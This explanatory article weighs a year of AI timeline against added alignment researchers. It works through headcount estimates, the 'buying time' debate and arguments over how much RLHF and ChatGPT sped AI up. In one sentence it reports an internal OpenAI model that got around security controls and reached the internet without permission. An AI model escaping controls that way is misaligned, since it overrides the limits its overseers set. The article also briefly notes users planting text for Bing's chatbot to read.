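# Exchange rates between a year of AI timeline and added alignment researchers

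## The two quantities and the exchange rate between them

Efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI depend on how much time is left before very powerful systems arrive and how many people work on making those systems safe. The exchange rate between the two is the number of additional safety researchers who would make up for the loss of one year. Several writers have tried to estimate it, mostly in forum posts and working papers, because some actions that add researchers may also shorten the time left.

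The usual example is a training programme that teaches students and engineers about the dangers of AI, pairs them with mentors and helps them find jobs. Many graduates go into alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, or into related safety work such as testing, security and policy. Others take jobs making AI more powerful. MATS, a large fellowship of this kind, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Some of the rest presumably build AI models. Critics raise a larger version of the same worry, that early efforts to build the safety field helped create the leading AI companies.

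Defenders of the programmes sometimes answer that they improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, but this ratio leaves out the effect on timelines. Suppose, in invented round numbers, that 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and that a programme sends 500 recruits to each side. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7. But if AI progress speeds up in proportion to the number of people working on it (a crude assumption), 5% more capabilities researchers also shorten a ten-year timeline to about nine and a half years. Whether 500 more safety researchers are worth losing nearly half a year depends on how much that time is worth, which the ratio doesn't measure.

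### A ratio of two marginal effects

The *timeline*, written T, is the number of years left until *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In models of this kind, the arrival of TAI is a deadline after which further safety preparation has little value. The *acceleration*, written a, is the number of years by which an action brings the arrival of TAI forward.

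*Marginal* describes the next unit added, as opposed to the average one. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the word this way when it claims that many marginal hires at large safety organisations would do more good by starting, or joining early, organisations that recruit and train others. This claim is about the people an employer only just decides to hire, so it could be true even if the employer's average staff member would not do more good by leaving.

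With these terms the exchange rate has a short definition. Let P(T, N) be the probability of an AI catastrophe when T years remain and N full-time safety researchers work from now until TAI. Then the exchange rate E is

E = (fall in P from one more year) / (fall in P from one more researcher) = (∂P/∂T) / (∂P/∂N).

Both derivatives are negative if time and researchers each lower the risk, so E comes out positive, and its unit is researchers per year. An action that adds n researchers and brings TAI forward by a years lowers the risk on balance when

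n > E × a.

In the invented example, n is 500 and a is about 0.48, so the programme is a net benefit only if a year is worth fewer than about 1,050 researchers. The rule is a linear approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. Adding 500 people to a field of 1,000 is a large change, and the last person added probably contributes less than the first.

Both n and a have to be *counterfactual* quantities, meaning differences from what would have happened without the action. Many engineers who join an AI company after a safety programme would have joined one anyway. If this is true of 400 of the 500 capabilities recruits, and half of the 500 safety recruits would have found safety jobs by themselves, the programme adds 250 safety researchers and shortens the timeline by about five weeks. It is then worthwhile as long as a year is worth fewer than roughly 2,500 researchers.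 If instead 400 of the safety recruits and only 100 of the capabilities recruits would have taken such jobs anyway, the threshold drops to 260. The threshold for the same programme can therefore differ nearly tenfold depending on what its graduates would otherwise have done.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% of them cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This suggests that recruiting programmes do change careers. As an estimate of n, it is weaker than it sounds, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and an important factor need not be a decisive one. The survey also can't be used to estimate a, because it covered only people in AI safety and so missed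 those whom the same projects led into capabilities work.

### Which unit, which year and whose risk

The size of E depends on whether the unit is people or researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year. A researcher who works from now until TAI supplies T researcher-years. If a year of timeline is worth 200 people and TAI is ten years off, those people supply 2,000 researcher-years and cost $500 million, assuming a full cost of $250,000 per researcher-year. If TAI is five years off, they supply 1,000 researcher-years and cost $250 million. So a writer who values a year of timeline at 200 people and another who values it at 2,000 researcher-years agree if TAI is ten years off, but differ by a factor of two if it is five years off.

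A price in dollars also assumes that money can be turned into researchers, which currently happens slowly. Experienced researchers who could supervise newcomers are scarce, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on the grants. A donor with $500 million could not simply buy the 2,000 researcher-years.

Researchers also differ in how much they contribute. Price's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, holds that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors. In a field of 400, 20 people would produce half the output, averaging 19 times as much per person as the other 380. Nobody has shown that the rule fits alignment research, but even a much milder skew would make "one researcher" an imprecise unit, so some models count quality-adjusted research years instead.

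The effect of adding or removing a year also depends on which year it is. In a field that grows by 20% annually, the tenth year contains about five times as many researcher-years as the first. If the field grows with the calendar, bringing TAI forward by a year removes the last year, when the field is largest. If it grows because impressive AI systems attract people and money, faster AI progress also brings the field's growth forward, and the loss falls more on the early years, when the field is small. 80,000 Hours gives some support to each view. It attributes part of the field's recent growth to the surge of interest that advanced language models produced, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting.

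Finally, the definition of P has to specify whose risk it measures. The definition above uses the probability of a catastrophe for the world as a whole. Someone who counts every future generation will accept a long delay for a small fall in that probability. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may not, since some of them will die during the delay of things that TAI might have cured. These two people can want different exchange rates even if they agree on every fact about researchers and timelines.

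### How many people do the work now

How much one more researcher adds depends on how many there already are, so the models need a headcount. Stephen McAleese tried to list the whole field in 2022 and again in 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth he fitted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | about 300 | about 600 | 21% |
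| Non-technical work (policy, governance, advocacy) | about 100 | about 500 | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | |

In 2025 he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated the safety staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. He describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The technical list has about 70 entries, with 604 active FTEs in one version and 620 in another. The non-technical list has between 45 and 49 entries.

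The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese assigned each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the series from 2010. A researcher who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the entire field, but the series has about 50. Overstating the early years lowers the estimated growth rate, so the true rate may well be higher than 21%. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its size at the time, and got 28% a year. This change of method may explain part of the apparent slowdown between the two analyses. For non-technical work he fitted a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth, so the 30% must be some kind of average. Comparing just the two snapshots gives 26% a year for technical research and 71% for non-technical work, though some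 of that 71% must reflect a wider definition.

McAleese counts people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. This leaves out academics and company researchers who do the same work under another name, as well as many Chinese institutes. He lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, but a member put its technical staff at 18. The list also overcounts in places. It includes one organisation twice and gives 25 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks in question. On balance, the total is probably too low. A reader who compared the two analyses noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, and estimated from this that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%.

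Only partial data are available for 2026. MATS commissioned a census of the field that spring, with publication planned for later in the year. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, reports a partial count by the data firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low and declined to give their own, and xAI did not reply.

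McAleese's 2025 lists include about 105 people at these companies, with none at xAI. A year's hiring cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between this and Glass.ai's count. Glass.ai included bug-bounty participants, fellows on temporary contracts and staff working on the mental-health effects of chatbots, whereas McAleese tried to count teams devoted full-time to technical safety or governance. Both definitions are reasonable, but the counts differ by a factor of about three and a half, even at the employers where counting should be easiest.

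Extrapolating McAleese's 2025 figures by one year at his growth rates gives about 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers, or nearly 1,400 in total. A large number of newcomers could quickly make this estimate wrong. One April 2026 estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships that year, more than the entire field he counted in 2025. It is unknown how many of them will find and keep safety jobs.

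### What goes into an estimate

Besides a headcount and a growth rate, a complete model needs a timeline, preferably as a spread of dates with probabilities, and an estimate of how far the action moves it. It needs the number of researchers the action really adds, how good they are, how long they stay and whether they recruit others. To get from research to safety, it needs estimates of how quickly returns fall as the field grows, how much of the work has to happen in sequence regardless of the number of people, and how much of it AI systems will take over before the deadline. It also needs a starting probability of catastrophe, an estimate of how an extra year changes that probability by routes other than research, such as new laws, and the downsides of waiting, if there are any. Authors usually leave several of these inputs out, which amounts to setting them at zero or at some convenient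 constant.

Nobody has measured an exchange rate, because that would require observing how the probability of catastrophe changes when the world gains a year and when it gains a researcher, and we can observe only one history. The published figures are judgements. Some authors estimate the ratio directly by intuition, while others guess the inputs and calculate the ratio from them. The easiest input to check is the number of people already in the field, and even that may be wrong by a factor of two.

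## The simplest conversion: a year for the whole field against one more person

The easiest way to put a number on the exchange rate is to assume that only the total amount of safety research matters. If R researchers work for T years, they produce R × T researcher-years. One more year adds R researcher-years, because everyone in the field works for that year. One more person adds T, because that person works until TAI arrives. The value of a year, counted in people, is then

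E = R / T.

With 600 technical researchers, roughly McAleese's 2025 count, and ten years left, an extra year adds 600 researcher-years and an extra person adds 10, so E is 60. With five years left, an extra person adds only 5, so it takes twice as many people to match the year, and E is 120. The extra year adds 600 researcher-years in both cases, worth $150 million at $250,000 each.

The formula also follows from the definition of E in terms of the probability of catastrophe. If that probability depends on people and time only through their product, the effect of one more researcher-year on it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. We can therefore calculate the exchange rate without knowing how much a researcher-year lowers the risk, or how quickly returns fall as research accumulates. But this also means that a year could be worth 60 researchers even if neither the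 year nor the researchers made much difference to the risk.

Replacing a lost year takes slightly more researchers than matching a gained one, because the added researchers have less time to work. A field of 600 needs 67 more to produce the same total work if a ten-year timeline shrinks to nine, and 150 more if a five-year timeline shrinks to four.

The invented training programme from the previous section does well by this standard. Its field had 1,000 safety researchers and ten years left, so a year was worth 100 people, well below the lowest of the three thresholds, 260. Someone who thinks such programmes do harm must therefore believe that they shorten the timeline by far more than in the example, or that a year is worth several times R / T.

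A year is probably worth more than the linear model implies. In that model, all researchers are equally good, the field stays the same size, every year is equally useful, and people can replace time without limit. Doubling the field from 600 to 1,200 would then be worth ten more years, which is hard to believe if some research has to happen in sequence. A growing field also has more than R people at work in its final year, and AI assistants may make that year even more productive.

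### The argument for buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used the same comparison in a LessWrong post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now argued that many of these people should try to delay powerful AI instead.

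They used "buying time" to mean work that lengthens timelines, makes AI companies more worried about catastrophe, or gives them concrete safety measures to adopt. Their examples were fairly technical. Researchers could turn abstract arguments into experiments, as in a paper on goal misgeneralisation, where an AI system appears to learn one goal but has learned another. They could design tests for dangerous behaviour that might lead a company to hold back a model. They could organise meetings between safety researchers and company staff, or persuade companies to publish fewer of the discoveries that speed up their competitors.

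The main argument was that delaying TAI has a multiplier. A researcher who delays it by a year gives the whole field another year, whereas one who does alignment research contributes one person's work. In the linear model, the delay adds R and the alignment research adds T.

Larsen and colleagues thought differences in talent made the multiplier larger. They found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, but this was a guess without measurements. If it is right, a median researcher who delays AI by a year also gives that year to researchers who will use it far better.

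How much this matters depends on how many such people there are, which they did not say. Suppose one researcher in twenty is worth 75 median researchers and the others are worth one each. A field of 600 then does as much research as 2,820 median researchers would, so with ten years left, a year is worth 282 median recruits, compared with 60 in the linear model. If only one in a hundred is that good, a year is worth 104. In the one-in-twenty case, recruiting four of these outstanding researchers would add slightly more research than an extra year.

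They also argued that some years are worth more than others. If a company stops just before deploying a very advanced system because a test exposed dangerous behaviour, the field gains end time. It then has more researchers than ever, a better understanding of the problem, some AI assistance, and a good idea of how the dangerous systems work. Slower progress throughout also gives the field more years to grow and learn, but they argued that it doesn't bring the last two advantages. A commenter called Mau pointed out that the two kinds of delay can conflict. If cautious companies slow down now and lose their lead over less cautious ones, they may have no lead left when a pause would be most useful.

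From this Larsen and colleagues concluded that about 40 to 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time, up from the roughly 20% they thought already did. They also wanted 20 to 40% of community-builders, who recruit for and organise the field, to do so, up from about 10%. The starting figures depend heavily on what counts as buying time. One reader thought that close to half of the field already met their definition, since it seemed to include most safety staff at AI companies.

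Larsen and colleagues supported the recommendation with a rough, unpublished calculation that they mentioned in a footnote. They estimated that each hour an alignment researcher spent on buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. If the field had 300 people, each doing one quality-adjusted hour of research per hour worked, one person would have to delay TAI by about two to six days per year of work to achieve that yield. They called several of their assumptions conservative, but readers can't check whether two to six days is reasonable without seeing the calculation.

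### When one person should switch

Wasil posted the piece under his first name on the Effective Altruism Forum as well, and the comments on Akash's copy (2022) contain a rule for when a person should switch. A commenter called Emrik proposed that someone of average ability should buy time if

m × p > n.

Here n is the number of years left before TAI, p is the number of people doing alignment research, and m is the number of years someone expects to delay TAI if they work on delaying it for all n years. If the average researcher does x units of work a year, someone who does research until TAI contributes x × n units. Someone who delays TAI by m years lets p people each do x units a year for m more years, which adds x × m × p units. Both totals include x, so it cancels when they are compared.

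The rule is the linear exchange rate applied to one person. It requires a delay of at least n / p years, which equals 1 / E. With 300 researchers and ten years left, a person has to delay TAI by about twelve days over a decade of work. With 600 researchers, six days is enough. The required delay shrinks as the field grows because more people benefit from each day.

Emrik noted that the rule treats research and buying time as independent, although each probably helps the other. The rule can also be misleading when many people follow it at once, since everyone who leaves research reduces the number who benefit from the delay. Larsen and colleagues wanted to go from roughly 20% of the field buying time to roughly half. In a field of 300, this would cut the number of people doing research from 240 to 150. If all of them are equally good and TAI is ten years away, the 240 would have produced 2,400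 researcher-years. The remaining 150 would need sixteen years to do the same, so the 90 who switch must together delay TAI by six years. Applying Emrik's rule to each of the 90 separately gives a total of less than four years.

The skew in talent changes this a great deal. If one in twenty of the 240 is worth 75 median researchers, and the 90 who leave are all median, the field loses only 8% of its output, and a delay of about ten months makes up for it. The recommendation therefore depends much more on the guess about talent than it appears to from the multiplier argument alone. It also depends on knowing who the best researchers are. Larsen and colleagues thought that six to twelve months of alignment work often shows whether someone has a reasonable chance of being among them, but that it is extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% of junior researchers will turn out to be exceptional.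 If one of the twelve exceptional people in this example switched by mistake, the field would lose nearly as much output as it would from the other 89 departures combined.

### Three hundred against thirty thousand

Linch, another commenter on the same forum, doubted that one person could meet even Emrik's low threshold. He had heard there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers, and he guessed that 30,000 people were trying to advance AI capabilities. He wrote that, on these figures, buying time is naively 100 times less efficient than research, so anyone who chooses it should be about 100 times better at it.

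The factor of 100 comes from assuming that each person's influence on AI progress is proportional to their share of the workforce. If 30,000 people drive AI progress, someone who cancels out the work of one of them for a year delays TAI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. That delay gives a field of 300 alignment researchers 300 × 1/30,000 = 0.01 extra researcher-years. If the same person spent the year on alignment research instead, they would add one researcher-year, which is 100 times as much.

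| Effect of one person's year spent buying time | Delay to TAI | Gain for a field of 300, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional influence on 30,000 people | 18 minutes | 0.01 |
| Break-even with doing research | 29 hours | 1 |
| Low estimate by Larsen and colleagues | about 2 days | 1.5 |
| High estimate by Larsen and colleagues | about 6 days | 5 |

Emrik replied that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out, because they make success less likely whether one does research or buys time. This is true of the break-even point, which depends only on the size of the safety field and the time left, but Linch's concern was how large a delay anyone can achieve. Linch answered that slowing AI down is directly opposed to the interests of the people building it, whereas alignment research need not be. If a safety technique were as easy to install as a free software package, the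 big AI companies would probably adopt it and might be grateful. Asking them to wait gets harder as more people have careers and money at stake. Emrik accepted much of this, but added that with a larger AI industry, good arguments can also reach more people and effective regulation is more valuable.

Both headcounts were rough, but better ones would probably not close the gap. Max Clarke, another commenter on the post, thought that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and about 3,000 were advancing capabilities, which leaves the ratio at 1 to 100. His figures help the case for buying time in a different way, because if the other 270 alignment researchers contribute little, the field loses little when they try something else. But Clarke stressed that it was a big "if" whether they could influence the 3,000. The partial staff count that Mint reported in 2026 gives about one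 safety employee for every 28 others at four leading AI companies. Many of those others do not do AI research, so there must be fewer than 28 capabilities researchers per safety employee. Even if there were only 10, buying time through proportional influence would be one-tenth as efficient as research.

### Influence over decisions

The argument for buying time can still hold despite Linch's objection if people affect AI progress through decisions rather than in proportion to their numbers. When a company postpones a training run, or a government requires tests before deployment, thousands of people have to follow the decision. Someone who helps bring about such a decision can have far more effect than 1/30,000 of the workforce. AI Impacts, a research group, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the safety community had dismissed such possibilities too quickly, often because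 it thought coordinating so many people was unrealistic.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. If TAI arrived six weeks later as a result, a field of 600 researchers would gain about 69 researcher-years. If persuasion led to this decision, the people responsible could have spent a combined 69 years of working time on it and still broken even.

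The real gain is almost certainly smaller, because one company's pause doesn't delay the whole world equally. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller research projects inside the company would continue and offset part of the delay. Competitors can also keep working. If TAI is delayed by a tenth of the six weeks, the field gains about 7 researcher-years. Persuaders can also take credit only for delay that would not have happened without them, and some pauses have other causes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

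A pause can also increase the number of people working on safety, which the simple comparison between time and people leaves out. UA.News reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring, safeguards and compliance teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Not all of this work is alignment research, but the number of people is substantial compared with a field of several hundred.

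But if buying time is worthwhile because of leverage, moving half the field into it is harder to justify. Emrik suggested that social influence follows a power law, with a few people having most of it, because influential people find it easier to gain more. In that case a few well-placed people could each delay TAI by weeks, while most who tried would achieve nothing. Larsen and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that success at buying time varies less between people than success at alignment research. They thought many median participants in a training programme could write useful papers about alignment failures or organise good meetings, but could not produce a major new idea. That may be true, but writing such a paper is very different from changing a company's decision, and 40 to 60% is a sensible target only if ordinary researchers can do both.

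### Attempts that backfire

So far, the worst outcome considered has been a wasted year. Several critics thought buying time could easily do harm, and Larsen and colleagues themselves warned that many of their proposals had serious downside risks.

Habryka, who wrote the most detailed criticism on LessWrong, believed that many efforts to buy time shorten timelines, because people who hear that advanced AI will be dangerous and enormously powerful often want to help build it so that they have a say in how it is used. He similarly thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence and trust had mainly helped the companies build AI faster, with little effect on how safely they did it. He also worried that political campaigning would tempt people in the safety community to exaggerate or lie, and would drive away its most honest members. Habryka still counted buying time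 among the best options for his own work, but the thought of 10,000 people attempting it frightened him.

Jan Kulveit doubted that the post would persuade the right people. He thought that anyone it could convince to give up technical research was probably a poor fit for ambitious attempts to buy time, and that an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one could easily do damage.

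Clarke argued that a failed research project leaves the world about where it would have been if the researcher had become a web developer, while a clumsy attempt to slow AI down can make other AI researchers hostile and spoil later attempts at cooperation. Technical research can also backfire. Another commenter, RobertM, replied that quite a lot of progress in capabilities had come from efforts originally meant to help alignment, and gave OpenAI as the most obvious example.

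Emrik's rule can account for these risks if m is an average over good and bad outcomes. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of delaying TAI by 30 days and a 40% chance of bringing it forward by 30 days. On average it delays TAI by six days, which is just enough for one person to break even in a field of 600 with ten years left. At a 50% chance of success the average delay is zero, and below that the project does harm on average. Most people in this position probably can't tell a 60% chance from a 45% one, so they can't say whether the project is worth doing.

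A delay can also increase the risk without shortening the timeline. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic slow down, a less careful company may build TAI first. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, but said this depended heavily on how soon TAI would arrive. They were willing to accept some of this risk because they thought most of the danger came from not having a solution to alignment, so having more time to find one mattered more than who built TAI first. Larsen still considered the risk of a less careful company winning the strongest argument against buying time. This risk is also a problem for the linear model, which assumes that an extra year adds research without changing who builds TAI.

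## How far one person or project moves the timeline

Even if a year is worth hundreds of researchers, bringing TAI forward by an hour does almost no harm. Whether an action is worthwhile therefore depends on its acceleration, a, and guesses about a range from minutes to months. Writers usually estimate a in one of two ways. They either divide AI progress among the people who work on it, or estimate how much extra investment an action brought into AI and how much sooner that money will produce TAI. The first method tends to give smaller numbers than the second, even for the same piece of work.

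### Shares of the effort

The share method estimates one person's effect from a headcount alone. If C people advance AI with equal influence, each brings TAI forward by 1/C of a year for every year they work. Linch used this method to get his figure of 18 minutes.

A safety researcher isn't trying to advance AI but may do so as a side effect, which writers in the field call a *capabilities externality*. Let k be its size, measured in average capabilities researchers. A year of safety work then shortens the timeline by k/C years, which costs a field of S safety researchers S × k/C researcher-years, and it adds one researcher-year. The work is a net benefit if

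k < C / S.

By Linch's figures, 30,000 people work on capabilities and 300 on safety. At that ratio, a safety researcher does net harm only if they advance AI a hundred times as much as a capabilities researcher does. Even with only ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, they would still have to advance it ten times as much.

Paul Christiano made a similar argument about his own work in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum in April 2021. He had just left OpenAI, where he had run an alignment team. Someone asked him to imagine that in a hundred years his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain why. He thought the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out better researchers, followed by his having persuaded people of false things. The last explanation on his list was that alignment work had hastened dangerous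 AI.

Daniel Filan replied that AI research may turn out very badly even if well-meaning people start it, so everyone working near it should watch for harm. Christiano answered that he wasn't trying to advance AI, and that even if he tried full-time, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that would be lost if AI arrived sooner. He made an exception for the possibility that alignment work hardly helps, and the same exception applies to the formula. If someone's safety work is worth a tenth of the average, the limit on k falls from 100 to 10.

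Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected to the assumption of equal influence. She argued that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they are probably right about some things that most of the machine-learning field has wrong, so they might contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. She accepted Christiano's overall point but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other researchers.

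Her objection concerns the size of k. When many people are about to have the same idea, the first to have it speeds things up very little. Someone who has it three years before anyone else can bring forward everything that depends on it by up to three years, but a headcount counts both people equally. The limit of 100 is generous even for influential people, though a few may come close to it.

### Christiano's estimate for his own work

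Christiano himself may be one of them. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains an AI model to give answers human raters prefer. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF. He expected simple RLHF to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the work of systems much more capable than they are. He was more interested in methods that might overcome this, such as having AI systems help the human judges, but these also require learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought such training was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would start on the harder problems. This is a fairly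 good example of what Barnes had in mind, since he was right about something most of the field had wrong.

In a footnote added long after he published the post, Christiano guessed "wildly" that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had, as a side effect, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps shortened timelines by a few days.

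The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But 0.3% is about 90 times the equal share of one person in 30,000. Linch's 30,000 was a guess for 2022, and fewer people probably worked on AI in 2018, so the true multiple is probably lower. If Christiano is right about his own influence, an equal share would badly understate it.

If AI arrives four and a half days sooner, a field of 300 loses about 3.6 researcher-years, and a field of 600 loses about seven. Christiano spent roughly four years at OpenAI. On the linear model with the larger field, his work there was a net benefit if he was worth at least about two average alignment researchers, which is not a demanding standard for someone of his influence. He thought the actual loss was even smaller, because so few people were working on AI risk in 2018 that a lost week contained little safety work. His argument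 is correct only if the safety field grows in response to AI progress rather than with the passage of time.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the damage was much greater. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, on top of the effect of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he expected much of the money to come from Google's internal budget. He attributed at least half of that increase to RLHF because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

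Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, partly because he and Habryka differed on what counts as AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. On this definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano accepted. He guessed that such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (here much the same as TAI) by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected less than a week.

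He gave no calculation, but he did list what the answer depends on, including how fast investment is growing and how quickly its returns diminish. A simple model shows how these matter. If investment grows by a fraction g each year and an action raises it permanently by a fraction x, investment reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years.

If investment grows by 77% a year, a 2% increase saves 13 days and a 5% increase saves 31. But AI also improves for reasons unrelated to the extra money, such as better algorithms that researchers would have found anyway. If investment accounts for half of all progress, TAI comes forward by only half as much, or about 6 to 16 days, which is close to Christiano's guess. The same increase saves more time when investment grows more slowly. At 30% a year, the 13 and 31 days become 28 and 68.

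The result also depends on the total investment to which the $10 billion is added. One commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, because at $900,000 a year per worker, including equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people, a large fraction of any big technology company's staff. He guessed that the major companies together would invest about $50 billion in 2023. Adding $10 billion to that total is a 20% increase, and with 77% growth the formula gives nearly four months before any discount for other sources of progress.

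Habryka's own adjustment has a similar effect. He thought a good part of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards general AI, and so would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and arrived at roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka remarked that the two ranges weren't hugely different, though his was still quite a bit higher.

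AI investment has since grown so much that $10 billion is small by comparison. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but $10 billion is now about five days of it. Habryka was right that the big companies would compete hard. The size of the increase also fits Christiano's view that the technology's usefulness matters more than any one product, because spending on this scale seems unlikely to have depended on the month a chatbot was released.

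### Who would have done it anyway

RLHF is responsible for the weeks attributed to ChatGPT only if ChatGPT would have had much less effect without it, and only for the time before someone else would have developed something equally good. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about both conditions.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easily accessible conversational assistant for the public, released when people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that training on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI had two versions of GPT-3.5, one with RLHF and one without, and comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference between them. Habryka replied that training on examples would have been a much more cumbersome way to control what a chatbot says, and that offensive remarks had been the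 main problem with earlier chatbots.

Some evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought the result was commercially unviable and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The chatbot also read web pages, and some users planted text for it to find. The case gives Habryka's view some support, but poor training data and hostile web pages could also explain much of the chatbot's behavior.

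They disagreed more about *replaceability*, how far someone else would have done the same work. Christiano was sure that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He argued that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models anyway. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman was motivated by safety and might have been talked out of it. Apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had built a similar system, and its founders came from OpenAI.

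Christiano therefore proposed asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved and how far forward in time it moved them. He expected that, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, the public would have realised how good language models had become. GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by about 15 weeks, and TAI by less, because much of AI progress doesn't depend on when investors become excited. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks requires either that ChatGPT started a race that GPT-4 would not have started, or that GPT-4 would also have had much less effect without RLHF.

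Replaceability reduces both the benefits and the harms of safety work. If others would have developed RLHF by 2022, Christiano's work gave alignment research only a few years' head start. He still valued the head start because it let people begin on the harder methods. But he acknowledged that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models. He had expected some of these methods to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. He considered this the most convincing argument that his work had made little difference, since people could have waited and studied approaches suited to smaller models in the meantime.

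### Credit that adds up to more than the total

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would greatly overcount the combined effect of the causes. AI investment also depended on the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Together, he wrote, such causes account for "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000% of the variance."

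Habryka answered with a rough estimate. He guessed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. With total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, product success would account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

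Christiano then pointed out a mistake in his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their effects. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a measure of how far it typically differs from its average. There is then room for a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, not just ten, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Counterfactual effects can also legitimately add up to more than the total. One commenter gave the example of two people who found a company that neither would have founded alone. Each has a counterfactual impact equal to the company's entire impact, so the sum is twice what the company achieved. Each founder is right to use the full figure when deciding whether to take part, but someone who judges a whole movement by adding up such figures will count the same effect several times. If a funder, a training programme and a researcher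 were all necessary for an advance that brought TAI forward by a week, their combined effect is still one week.

### The months charged to Anthropic

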